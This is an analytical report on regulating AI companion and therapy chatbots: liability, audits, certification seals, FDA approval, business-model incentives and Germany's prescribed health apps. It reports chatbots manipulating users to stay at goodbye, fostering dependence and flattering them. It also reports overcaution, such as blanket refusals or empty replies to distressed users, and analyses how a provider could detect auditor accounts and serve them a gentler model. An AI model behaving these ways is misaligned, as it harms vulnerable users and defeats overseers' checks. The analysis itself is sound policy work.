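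American states are adding further laws piecemeal. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Connecticut's SB 5 focuses on protecting minors. In August 2026 a California Assembly committee cleared SB 300, which includes measures against manipulative engagement techniques and the fostering of emotional dependence. The bill would bring American law closer to addressing overtreatment, but courts would have to decide when warmth starts to foster dependence, a difference that Kirk and colleagues needed a randomised trial to detect.

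At the federal level, the FTC has mostly sought information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, to describe how they protect children who use companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. Earlier that year, three organisations sent the FTC a complaint alleging that Luka, the maker of Replika, used fake testimonials and manipulative sales prompts. Like Pennsylvania's claim about the supposed psychiatrist, these allegations concern things an investigator can check.

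Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million in 2025 for inadequate age checks, for processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, and for telling users too little about what it did with their data. Privacy law was useful here because the authority didn't have to show that Replika had made anyone lonelier, but for the same reason the fine did little to improve the support Replika provides.

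### When providers withdraw

Companies can also comply by leaving the market. After China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services. The Associated Press' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) reports that Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye, cried for days and still misses him.

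The rules didn't ban companions but, as Yang describes them, call for reminders, crisis intervention and an easy way to exit, all of which a large technology company could build. The companies still suspended entire features, including custom romantic partners and recreations of dead relatives. One likely reason is that companions were a sideline for these firms. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would risk a great deal for a small gain by keeping a service that might bring it into conflict with regulators.

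In a reversal of the judgment-proof problem, strict rules may drive out the companies that have the most to lose and are best able to afford safeguards, leaving lonely users with firms that have little to lose. The Chinese closures and the reluctance of Character.AI's potential buyers both fit this pattern, but two cases cannot establish it. Withdrawal is not always a mistake, since some of the services that closed may have been doing harm.

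Users suffer a real loss in any case. When Replika restricted its romantic features under regulatory pressure in February 2023, users described grief, much as GPT-4o users later did. Courts that count only the harm a chatbot does will miss the harm of taking it away, because users like Li have nobody obvious to sue. Requiring ByteDance to give several weeks' notice and let people keep their conversations would have cost the company very little.

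### Defensive caution

A provider that fears lawsuits may protect itself in ways that leave users worse off. Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 suicidal people, helps 50 of them survive and contributes to the death of one. The provider may have to pay damages for that death, but it is not paid for helping the 50. Refusing to talk to suicidal users would remove the risk of a lawsuit but result in 49 more deaths.

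The evidence that liability makes companies restrict AI support excessively is suggestive at best. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025, a step the company described as more conservative than its peers' approach. This followed lawsuits by Garcia and other parents, so it is evidence that legal pressure changes companies' behaviour. It is not evidence that the change was excessive, because the restriction may well have protected some teenagers. 404 Media describes new filters, age checks and a blander model at Character.AI, and quotes a user who called the model "lobotomized". It blames both regulation and the company's poor finances, and a cheaper model could feel bland for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

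General assistants, at least, don't seem to be turning away many distressed adults, since most chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested offered to keep talking. The clearest case of over-blocking is a model in DistressBench whose safety filter returned empty replies, but poor tuning could explain that as easily as fear of a lawsuit.

In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared American states that had limited malpractice liability with states that hadn't. The limits reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering some of the treatment to protect themselves from lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits could instead lead chatbot providers to give too little support, because a cautious provider offers less conversation or none, whereas a cautious doctor orders another test and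 usually gets paid for it. Researchers could test this by sending the same distressed messages from California, where users can sue under SB 243, and from New York, whose companion law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and comparing the replies.

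## Certification, audits and independent assessment

Courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and only if that person can prove it. A certifier, a third party that confirms a product meets a stated standard, could test a chatbot before it harms anyone. This suits a credence good, because one expert assessment can serve millions of users who couldn't do it themselves. But users who can't judge a chatbot can't easily judge its certifier either, so a lot depends on what the certifier checks and who pays for it.

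### What a certifier could check

An app's design is the easiest thing to check. A certifier can find out in an afternoon whether an app tells users they are talking to an AI, or whether it messages people who have been away. Checking that a goodbye ends the conversation takes longer, because replies vary. De Freitas and colleagues sent Flourish 200 goodbyes and got no manipulative replies. If 1.5% of Flourish's replies to goodbyes were manipulative, this result would occur only about one time in twenty, so the true rate is probably lower. To be equally sure that the rate is below 1%, a certifier would need to send about 300 goodbyes and get no manipulative replies.

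A certification mark for an app's design gives users verifiability, meaning they can tell what the app supplies but not whether they need it. If the widower's companion app has a mark for letting people leave at once, he can be fairly sure that it won't press him to stay, but he still doesn't know whether an hour a night is too much. The provider still earns more the longer he subscribes. Verifiability did little for buyers in the 2011 laboratory markets because prices still rewarded sellers for providing the wrong treatment. A design mark can at least rule out a tactic altogether. But if it rules out only pleading and arm-grabbing, a provider can switch to having the app hint that it has one more thing to say, which was the tactic that kept people longest.

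Behavioural tests examine what a chatbot tells someone in trouble. An auditor can send messages from an imaginary person in crisis and compare the replies with what clinicians would want, as the DistressBench researchers did. A good score is evidence of how that version of the chatbot responds to that kind of message, but not that users end up better off. A provider that knows the test messages can also train its model on them.

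A certifier with access to a company's records could also check its objective, including what it rewards in training and which product versions it keeps. In Erlei's experiment, buyers moved to considerate sellers once they could see the sellers' real instructions. A certifier could confirm that a company's published instructions are the real ones. But a good objective doesn't guarantee a good result, and even a charity could pass this check and still make its chatbot too warm.

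Only a check on outcomes directly tests whether the support helped. The certifier would randomly assign people to use the product or not, then compare their mood, sleep and friendships months later. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.8, about the size of Therabot's, takes 25 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.06, the gap that Kirk and colleagues found between personal and political conversations, takes about 4,400. The provider would probably have replaced the model before a six-month trial of that size ended.

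### Trust seals on websites

Online shoppers in the 1990s couldn't tell which sites would flood them with spam or infect their computers, so private organisations began to sell seals of trustworthiness. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million of the web's most popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board Edelman sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated system entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs it found and check for spyware.

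| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman found that TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing its seal should have made a shopper trust a site less. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for traffic, and when the comparison covered only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

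Dubious sites have a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. It also lost a fee whenever it turned a site away. It revoked two certificates in ten years and concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006), responding to an early version of the study, wrote that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still be misleading if applicants were worse than average before they applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned privacy. But Edelman argues that users took the seals as general signs of good conduct.

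BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and the sites it certified were slightly more trustworthy than the rest, though with only three untrustworthy sites among 287, the difference wasn't statistically significant. BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, so payment by the certified company doesn't always make a seal unreliable. But its checks were slow, a backlog built up, and it eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

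TRUSTe's seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites certified in January 2006. These figures assume that sites behaved in the past as they did when Edelman studied them. Early members' good reputations may have made the seal valuable to less trustworthy sites that joined later. A mark for AI support could also become less reliable, even if its first holders deserved it.

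SiteAdvisor rated sites whether or not they had applied. An auditor could do the same for every popular companion app, so that a bad app couldn't avoid a rating by not applying for one.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year reform:

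- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit of most plants would have cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

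Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit, often with a reading just below it. The reform cut such false reports by 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the reform polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut back.

Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so their incentives explain much of the dishonesty. The old system already had formal safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant and the threat of losing accreditation, but they achieved little while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

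Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a single package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat readings, a plant could pay an auditor privately for a good report.

Gujarat's regulator can also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest audit report. Losing a voluntary certification mark would harm an AI provider much less.

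### An audit scheme for AI support

Nobody has run a scheme like Gujarat's for AI support, but its rules would transfer quite well. Each large provider could pay into a common fund according to its number of users, and the fund would choose auditors at random and pay them a flat fee. A levy of one cent per user per month on an app with twenty million users, about the size of Character.AI in May 2026, would raise $2.4 million a year. Charging by size would keep the levy affordable for small companies. Membership would have to be compulsory, because providers that expected to fail an audit would otherwise stay out.

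A second team would repeat a random share of the tests without seeing the first team's results. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, the teams would have to compare failure rates over hundreds of messages. They would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. That is feasible when a chatbot answers a goodbye by pleading with the user to stay, but much harder when a reply fails to calm someone, since clinicians often disagree about such replies. Auditors' pay should therefore depend on accuracy only for the clear-cut tests.

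Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could run their filters on those days. A provider that recognised an auditor's account could likewise switch it to a gentler model. Auditors would need accounts on the public app that look like those of ordinary users, just as the undercover patient appeared to the Zurich dentists to be an ordinary patient. Some accounts should have months of history, because safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

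Chatbots also change much faster than factories. In all five pairs that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer version of a chatbot was quicker to stop urging users to seek outside help. A certification mark should therefore name the version it covers and lapse when the provider replaces that version. Auditors could briefly test how the chatbot responds to goodbyes and crisis messages after every update, and run a full audit once a year. They would have to write new test messages each time, because providers could train on the old ones.

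### Benchmarks, ratings and reports

Researchers have built many of the tests that such auditors would need. *INTIMA* (2025) sorts chatbot replies by whether they reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries or do neither. The reinforcing category includes flattery and attempts to keep the user engaged beyond answering the question. *CompanionBench* (2026) also penalizes excessive caution. On its scale for boundaries and safety, a chatbot gets the lowest score if it misses a crisis or fosters dependence, but also if it refuses coldly and tells the user to consult a professional.

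*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest of these tests. A language model played teenagers and adults in six-turn conversations with ten general-purpose models, and another model graded the 48,540 conversations against 809 criteria. The ten models showed the helpful behaviour under test in 68.7% of cases but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. For psychological harms, they avoided it in 44.6% of cases.

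The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. Scores for helpful behaviour ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%, and scores for avoiding harm from 29.8% to 68.4%. The range was widest for social relationships, where the harms include using pet names and encouraging isolation. One model avoided these harms in 17.3% of conversations and another in 83.3%. A certification mark that rewarded only helpfulness would make most models look alike.

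The results are less reliable for single behaviours. The models were 20 percentage points less likely with teenagers than with adults to give emotional support without signs of building dependence, such as professing affection. But each criterion had only three scenarios per age group, or thirty conversations across the ten models, so the gap amounts to about six conversations.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also found that in 83.3% of the cases experts reviewed, most of them agreed with the automated grader. If the grader misjudges 16.7% of both harmful and harmless responses, a chatbot that avoids a harm 95% of the time would score about 80%, and one that avoids it 70% of the time would score about 63%. A certifier would have to allow for these errors when setting its pass mark, or have people check the conversations near the threshold.

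Simulated users can't show how real users change. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) instead examines transcripts of people talking to AI companions for warning signs. Common signs included people letting the AI decide whether they were overthinking a relationship. In 12.5% of transcripts the AI seemed to affect the person's emotions, for instance by making them nervous or tearful, and in 6.9% the person treated it as uniquely responsible for meeting their needs. An auditor with a sample of real conversations could check whether such signs became more common after an update, though users would have to consent to a stranger reading their conversations.

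Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media publish ratings for parents. Common Sense Media chooses which products to test, so it avoids TRUSTe's problem of attracting less trustworthy applicants. Its verdicts on Claude and ChatGPT for Teens differed sharply. Companies have also begun to help set standards. Grow Therapy (2026), an American therapy company, announced a partnership with Stanford University to develop safety standards for AI in mental health. The company will know things about therapy that outsiders don't, but it also has an interest in a standard its own products can meet.

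Governments can require providers to report on themselves. From July 2027, California will require them to report how often they refer users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot notices people in danger, or that it gives a hotline number to anyone who sounds sad.

### Medical approval and the closure of Woebot

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a company to prove that a medical device works before selling it. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to treat an illness. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on the website of the mental-health app Veisund, counted 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices in September 2026, none of which was a generative-AI product for a mental-health condition. Moen also explains that the FDA's guidance on wellness products covers claims about managing stress but not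 claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. A companion app that offers to help people unwind can therefore avoid the proof required of one that offers to treat their anxiety.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, makes a similar distinction. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose and what the software does.

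In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted independent investigators to run trials "over a substantial duration of time" and labels to warn against overuse. They noted that the link between how much patients use such a device and how well they do may not be well understood. They also thought that waiting lists may not be ideal comparison groups. The Therabot trial used a waiting list, yet Xi's summary for doctors, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (2026), gave the trial the top grade for evidence.

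According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on generally available AI tools. Those are the tools most people use for emotional support.

Woebot, a chatbot launched in 2017, led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't approval (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The company shut the app on 30 June 2025. Founder Alison Darcy told the health-news site STAT that it did so because meeting the FDA's requirements was costly and difficult, and that this was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI (Aguilar, 2025).

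Darcy's account is economically plausible, though it is only one side of the story and free general assistants may have hurt Woebot as well. To use invented numbers, if proving that an app works costs $10 million and an approved app can charge $20 a year more than an unproven one, the company needs 500,000 paying users to recover the cost within a year. Users who can't tell whether an app helps them are unlikely to pay that premium, so the company needs a buyer who can evaluate the evidence, such as an insurer. Germany has created one by having its public health insurance pay for approved health apps.

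Some apps close for reasons other than the cost of proof. Joe Braidwood shut down the therapy app Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*), but users can't count on every founder to do the same.

The FDA is now piloting a cheaper route, called TEMPO, in which it intends not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, for devices used in care that a new Medicare payment model is expected to cover. MedTech Dive reports that the participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone under a clinician's oversight. Limbic will collect data on how patients fare, which can reveal crises. Without a comparison group, though, the data can't show whether the calls helped, because depression often lifts without treatment.

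The same idea may spread beyond the pilot. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. It raised this in an August 2026 discussion paper, which the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency received hundreds of comments, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

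Monitoring after sale works well when patients notice that something has gone wrong, but someone whose chatbot has slowly replaced their friends may never complain. If the FDA lets companies sell these products before providing evidence, it will need them to measure mood and social contact in users and in similar people who don't use the product.

### Separating the check from the conversation

In many countries doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them, partly so that the person who decides what a patient needs doesn't profit from the sale. Drivers could similarly pay an inspector to find the fault, then take the written diagnosis to any garage. For AI support, a clinician or a tool run by an unconnected organization could ask users every few months how they are doing. Neither the clinician nor the organization would earn anything from users staying with the app.

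The threat of a second opinion may not be enough, since it did not significantly change what the Zurich dentists recommended. Someone has to carry out the check, and the user has to act on it.

If a clinician charged $40 for a short check every three months, the checks would cost $160 a year per user. That is more than the roughly $120 a year for Character.AI's paid tier, and most users of companion apps pay nothing. A questionnaire about mood, sleep and time with friends could cut the cost by deciding who needs to see the clinician. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users need care, and the questionnaire flags 40 of them along with 95 people who don't. The clinician would then see 135 people instead of 1,000, which would cost $5.40 per user each time, or about $22 a year, but the questionnaire would miss ten people who need care.

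A clinician's assessment of a user is much better at finding an unmet need than at judging the app. A clinician can recognise serious depression in someone who thinks they are only tired. But if that person's mood has slipped a little since spring, the clinician can't tell any better than the user can whether the app is responsible.

A second chatbot could assess the first almost for free, and some users already ask AI whether their own use is healthy. But if the second chatbot was also trained to please people, it may flatter them as the first did, and a rival provider might have its own reasons to find fault. A tool from a health service or charity would avoid this conflict of interest, but its provider would still need a reason to make it careful. In Balafoutas and colleagues' model, a selfish expert who faces no penalty for mistakes makes no effort to diagnose well. Clinicians have professional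 duties and can be sued, and that accountability is part of what users pay for.

An auditor who read users' conversations would learn more than a questionnaire could reveal, but another organisation would then hold users' most private messages and might not keep them private. Character.AI, for example, put its users' chat histories up for auction after filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026. A questionnaire that stays on the user's phone and shows the result only to them would avoid this risk, but nobody else would know if a person in danger ignored the result.

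An outside assessor who asks ten questions every three months will miss things that a daily companion picks up. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, so a separate check might have found nothing. Some people would also avoid a compulsory check. In the FDA's hypothetical case, the patient had always refused therapy but was willing to try software. The advisers wanted a clinician to evaluate such patients fully before prescribing it. That is reasonable for a product sold as treatment for depression, but if the same rule applied to everyone who wanted company in the evening, many would probably move to an app that ignored it.

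At Limbic, a clinician remains responsible for each patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, so patients don't have to start again with a stranger to have their treatment checked. But the clinician is part of the service Limbic sells, so they are less independent than an outside doctor would be.

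## Business models compared by the incentives they create

An outside clinician earns the same whether or not a user keeps the app, and we can ask whether the provider does too. For example, does the widower's provider earn more, less or the same when he joins a choir and no longer needs company every evening?

A user might keep his account but talk for twenty minutes instead of an hour, or he might close the account. The table separates these cases because some providers gain from shorter conversations but lose when a user leaves.

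| Who pays, and for what | If the user talks less but stays | If the user recovers and leaves | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, flat subscription | Earns slightly more | Earns less | Extra months of support |
| User, per message or minute | Earns less | Earns less | Longer conversations |
| User, gifts and upgrades | Usually earns less | Earns less | Selling closeness to the most attached users |
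| Advertisers | Earns less | Earns less | More time in the app, and advice that suits advertisers |
| Employer or insurer, per enrolled person | Earns slightly more | Earns the same until the contract ends | Too little support |
| Insurer, by outcome | Earns about the same | Earns more, if the recovery counts | Choosing easy users and coaching their answers |
| Government or charity, by grant | Earns the same | Earns the same | Neglect, or chasing usage figures |

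These predictions follow from the money alone, and the farewell audit found no clear match between an app's sources of revenue and its behaviour.

### When users pay

Under a flat fee such as Character.AI's $9.99 a month, subscribers who chat little cost the least to serve, but those who chat a lot may be slower to cancel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a subscription costs $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 5 cents. The company earns about $39 from a subscriber who talks for an hour a week and cancels after four months, and about $102 from one who talks for an hour every night and stays a year. It would rather have the nightly user, despite the much higher cost of serving them. If that user stayed the extra eight months more out of habit than because of any benefit, those months are overtreatment.

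Most users of companion apps pay nothing. Character.AI spends $10 million a month on computing for some twenty million users, or about 50 cents each a month. A free user is worth that to the company only as a future subscriber, an audience for adverts or an addition to the user count it shows investors.

Longer plans weaken the pressure to win a renewal every month. Replika has sold lifetime subscriptions, and once someone has bought one, every further conversation costs the company money. A provider that cared only about money would then want the customer to lose interest.

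Charging by the minute does the reverse. In 2023 CarynAI, a voice chatbot modelled on the influencer Caryn Marjorie, cost a dollar a minute. At that price the widower's hour a night would cost $1,800 a month, which he would notice. A high price per minute protects people who watch their spending but does the most harm to people who can't stop. If the price only covered the cost of each minute, the provider would gain nothing by prolonging the conversation. This is the reasoning behind equal markups.

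With paid upgrades, companies charge users for a closer relationship with the AI. *Always There. Yours for a Subscription* (Ruchica S, 2026) reports that Replika's documentation advertises the Ultra tier as offering "deeper, more meaningful conversations and emotional connection". Other paid features include relationship status, voice messages and background calls. A company selling closeness has a reason to keep the free version slightly distant and to offer the upgrade once a user is attached. Buyers can't easily check whether the paid conversations are deeper or only warmer.

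Revenue from gifts for the companion, such as clothes bought with in-app currency, depends even more on users' attachment. Mobile games earn much of their revenue from a few heavy spenders. If companion apps do too, their designers will focus most on the users who are least able to leave.

### Doctors paid by the service or by the patient

A charge per message resembles *fee for service*, where a doctor is paid for each test or treatment. A fixed fee per enrolled person resembles *capitation*, where a doctor earns the same for each patient however much care the patient gets. Economists have compared the two in the laboratory, where they can change only the payment method.

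Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, asked 42 medical students in Bonn to act as doctors. Each student chose from 0 to 10 units of care for each of 15 imaginary patients, and the screen showed how much each choice would earn the student and benefit the patient. The researchers donated the value of the patients' benefits to a charity that paid for real cataract operations, so treating an imaginary patient poorly reduced the money for real ones.

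Twenty students worked under fee for service and 22 under capitation.

| Best amount for the patient | Average supplied, fee for service | Average supplied, capitation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Patients who needed little care lost 15% of their possible benefit under fee for service and 7% under capitation. Patients who needed a lot lost 6% under fee for service and 17% under capitation, though that difference could be due to chance. The students chose the most profitable amount of care only 8% of the time, and two students under fee for service and four under capitation gave every patient the ideal amount.

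In *Custom-made health-care*, another experiment, subjects paid by fee for service gave about 8 units to every type of patient for whom 10 was most profitable, regardless of need, so the patients who needed least received the largest excess. An app that charges by the message would do much the same if one design kept both a bored commuter and a bereaved man talking.

Real doctors seem to overtreat less than students in laboratory experiments. In *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, one group of students working under fee for service gave low-need patients about one unit too many and another gave about two, while the doctors always gave them the right amount. Outside the laboratory, however, doctors ordered many more MRI scans after buying their own scanners and billing for the scans themselves, according to a study of American Medicare data by Baker, cited by Balafoutas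 and Kerschbamer.

The laboratory patients accepted whatever they got and paid nothing, so these experiments may exaggerate how much a provider could harm users who can leave. They understate the harm in another respect, because the students saw each patient's loss on the screen before choosing, whereas a product team usually sees a graph of how many users returned.

### A fee for each person enrolled

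Wysa sells its mental-health chatbot to employers, insurers and health services. Buyers of workplace counselling commonly pay for everyone covered, including people who never call. Under that arrangement, a provider earns most from a large contract that few people use. The capitation results suggest that people with serious needs would suffer most.

But the contract comes up for renewal. If a personnel manager renews because 30% of staff logged in, the provider gains by nudging people to log in, whether or not they feel better for it. An employer's aims can also differ from a worker's. Suppose a chatbot helps someone see that her job is making her ill, and she resigns. She is better off, but her employer has lost a member of staff because of a tool it paid for.

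A large buyer can at least compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't, which no single user can do. An employer with twenty offices could introduce it in ten chosen at random, ask employees in all twenty about their mood and sleep for a year, and cancel if the two groups did not differ.

### Adverts in the conversation

An hour of conversation costs a subscription provider money, but it earns some for a provider that shows adverts. Rijo reports that PubMatic, an advertising exchange, opened automated buying of advertising space inside chatbot conversations in December 2025, and that Taboola offered its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. However, the research firm EMARKETER expected over 80% of American AI advertising spending in 2026 to go to adverts beside AI content instead of inside chats.

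Companion apps can also make money from what users tell them. According to Muldoon and Parke, a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots found that more than 90% sold users' data to third parties.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for American adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It said that adverts would not affect ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it did not optimise for time spent. It also ruled out adverts for users under 18 and near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

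In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking might later see an advert for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership.

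Much emotional support falls outside both lists. A breakup or a quarrel with a sister is not obviously a health topic, and a dating app might pay well to reach someone who has just gone through a breakup. Each company also decides for itself whether a conversation touches a forbidden subject. If it uses software to decide, the software may miss a user who mentions poor sleep and avoiding friends while asking for a recipe, as most of the assistants did in the British safeguarding test.

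Topic limits on adverts also leave in place the main incentive, which is to keep users coming back. Someone who talks about grief for twenty minutes without seeing an advert is still worth more to the company if they return to ask about holidays, because it can show them adverts then. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent addresses this more directly, but outsiders can't check it without the company's internal records.

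The topic limits are easier to test. A researcher could open pairs of accounts that differ only in one conversation, such as one about a divorce, and compare the adverts each account receives over the next month. The researcher could also compare answers from accounts with and without adverts to test whether a sponsor had influenced the advice. The behaviour of the Indian insurance agents who worked on commission is a reason to run these tests.

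### Germany's apps on prescription

In Germany, an expert chooses the product for the user. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists there have prescribed health apps, known as DiGA, and public health insurers have paid for them. Thirty-five of the apps have been for mental illness. Most of these are structured courses, not companions, so we can learn about this way of paying from them but very little about AI friendship.

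An app must be a certified medical device, and its maker must show that it improves patients' health or their care. A federal agency, BfArM, decides within three months. An app without proof can enter on trial for a year, extendable to two, if its medical risk is low.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the association of the public insurers, counted 74 apps admitted by the end of 2025. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they entered. Of the 60 admitted on trial, 34 later became permanent, 16 were removed and 10 were still on trial. Doctors, therapists and insurers had issued 1.9 million prescriptions or approvals, patients had activated 1.6 million of them, and insurers had spent about €400 million.

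The system has removed products whose makers couldn't show a benefit, which no market for companion apps does. It has also been expensive. Makers set their own price for the first year, and these prices averaged €544. The 40 prices settled by negotiation or arbitration average €227 for three months, 59% below what the same apps previously charged. Insurers can reclaim the difference only from the thirteenth month, and they paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for apps that were later removed.

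Insurers find it hard to reclaim money in practice. The migraine app sinCephalea stayed on trial for more than three years at €690, partly because a court ordered its reinstatement after BfArM removed it from its list. Its maker then entered insolvency proceedings, and the insurers expect to lose most of a claim worth more than €10 million. Nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025.

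Because the insurer pays a fixed price per prescription, a maker gains nothing from an extra hour of use but a great deal from an extra patient. Makers have responded by recruiting patients. They are allowed to advertise to the public, unlike makers of prescription drugs, and some offer "prescription services" in which a patient completes a short online questionnaire and then sees an unfamiliar doctor by video. A fixed fee would cause the same shift from keeping users to recruiting them in the invented example of AI support. Patients can also get follow-up prescriptions, so makers still have some reason to prolong treatment.

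The insurers' association has an interest in low prices, and BVMed, the manufacturers' association, objects in its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026) that looking at costs in isolation is too narrow. But researchers outside the insurers have made similar criticisms to the insurers', as in FAU's press release *Hohe Preise trotz mangelhaft nachgewiesener Wirksamkeit* (2025), whose title refers to high prices despite poorly proven effectiveness. In August 2026 one group of insurers demanded a trial period of at least 14 days, a contribution from patients, and an end to freely set first-year prices, according to AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

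AI support would fit awkwardly into the scheme. Many apps face a price ceiling until a price is negotiated, but apps whose main function relies on AI do not, so a chatbot's maker would have more freedom than most to set its initial price. Even negotiated prices average about €76 a month, several times the price of Character.AI's paid tier.

### Paying for results

If a provider earned money only when users got better, it would want them to recover quickly and leave. An experiment suggests that paying for quality can work when the payer knows what good care looks like. In *Physicians’ Incentives, Patients’ Characteristics, and Quality of Care* (2021), Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues tested 87 students and 20 practising doctors in a task like the one in Bonn. They first paid everyone by fee for service or capitation, then added a bonus for choosing an amount of care within one unit of the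 patient's ideal.

The bonus cut the average distance from the ideal by about two thirds under both systems, and patients' share of the possible benefit rose from about 71% to about 90%. Everyone made the bonus decisions last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The bigger obstacle to copying the bonus is that the researchers had set the ideal amount themselves and could offer a larger bonus where the temptation was greater, such as for mildly ill patients under fee for service.

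Germany has to pay health apps for results without knowing how much use is best for each patient, and a buyer of AI support would face the same problem. Since January 2026, at least 20% of each app's payment has had to depend on performance, according to Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026). Makers must report patients' weekly minutes of use, how often they interact with the app, and how many stop using it. They must also collect optional patient questionnaires on satisfaction and health. The first figures are due by April 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the scheme improves care.

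Covington doubts that it will, and the insurers and makers both call it bureaucratic. The health ministry (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2025) left the negotiators to decide how the figures should change the price. If more minutes raised the price and more patients stopping lowered it, the scheme would recreate the incentive to prolong treatment, because a patient who recovers and stops looks the same in the figures as one who gives up. But makers must also state the recommended weekly minutes and the longest intended period of use. Comparing actual use with the stated amounts would show overuse as well as underuse, and regulators could ask the same of companion app makers.

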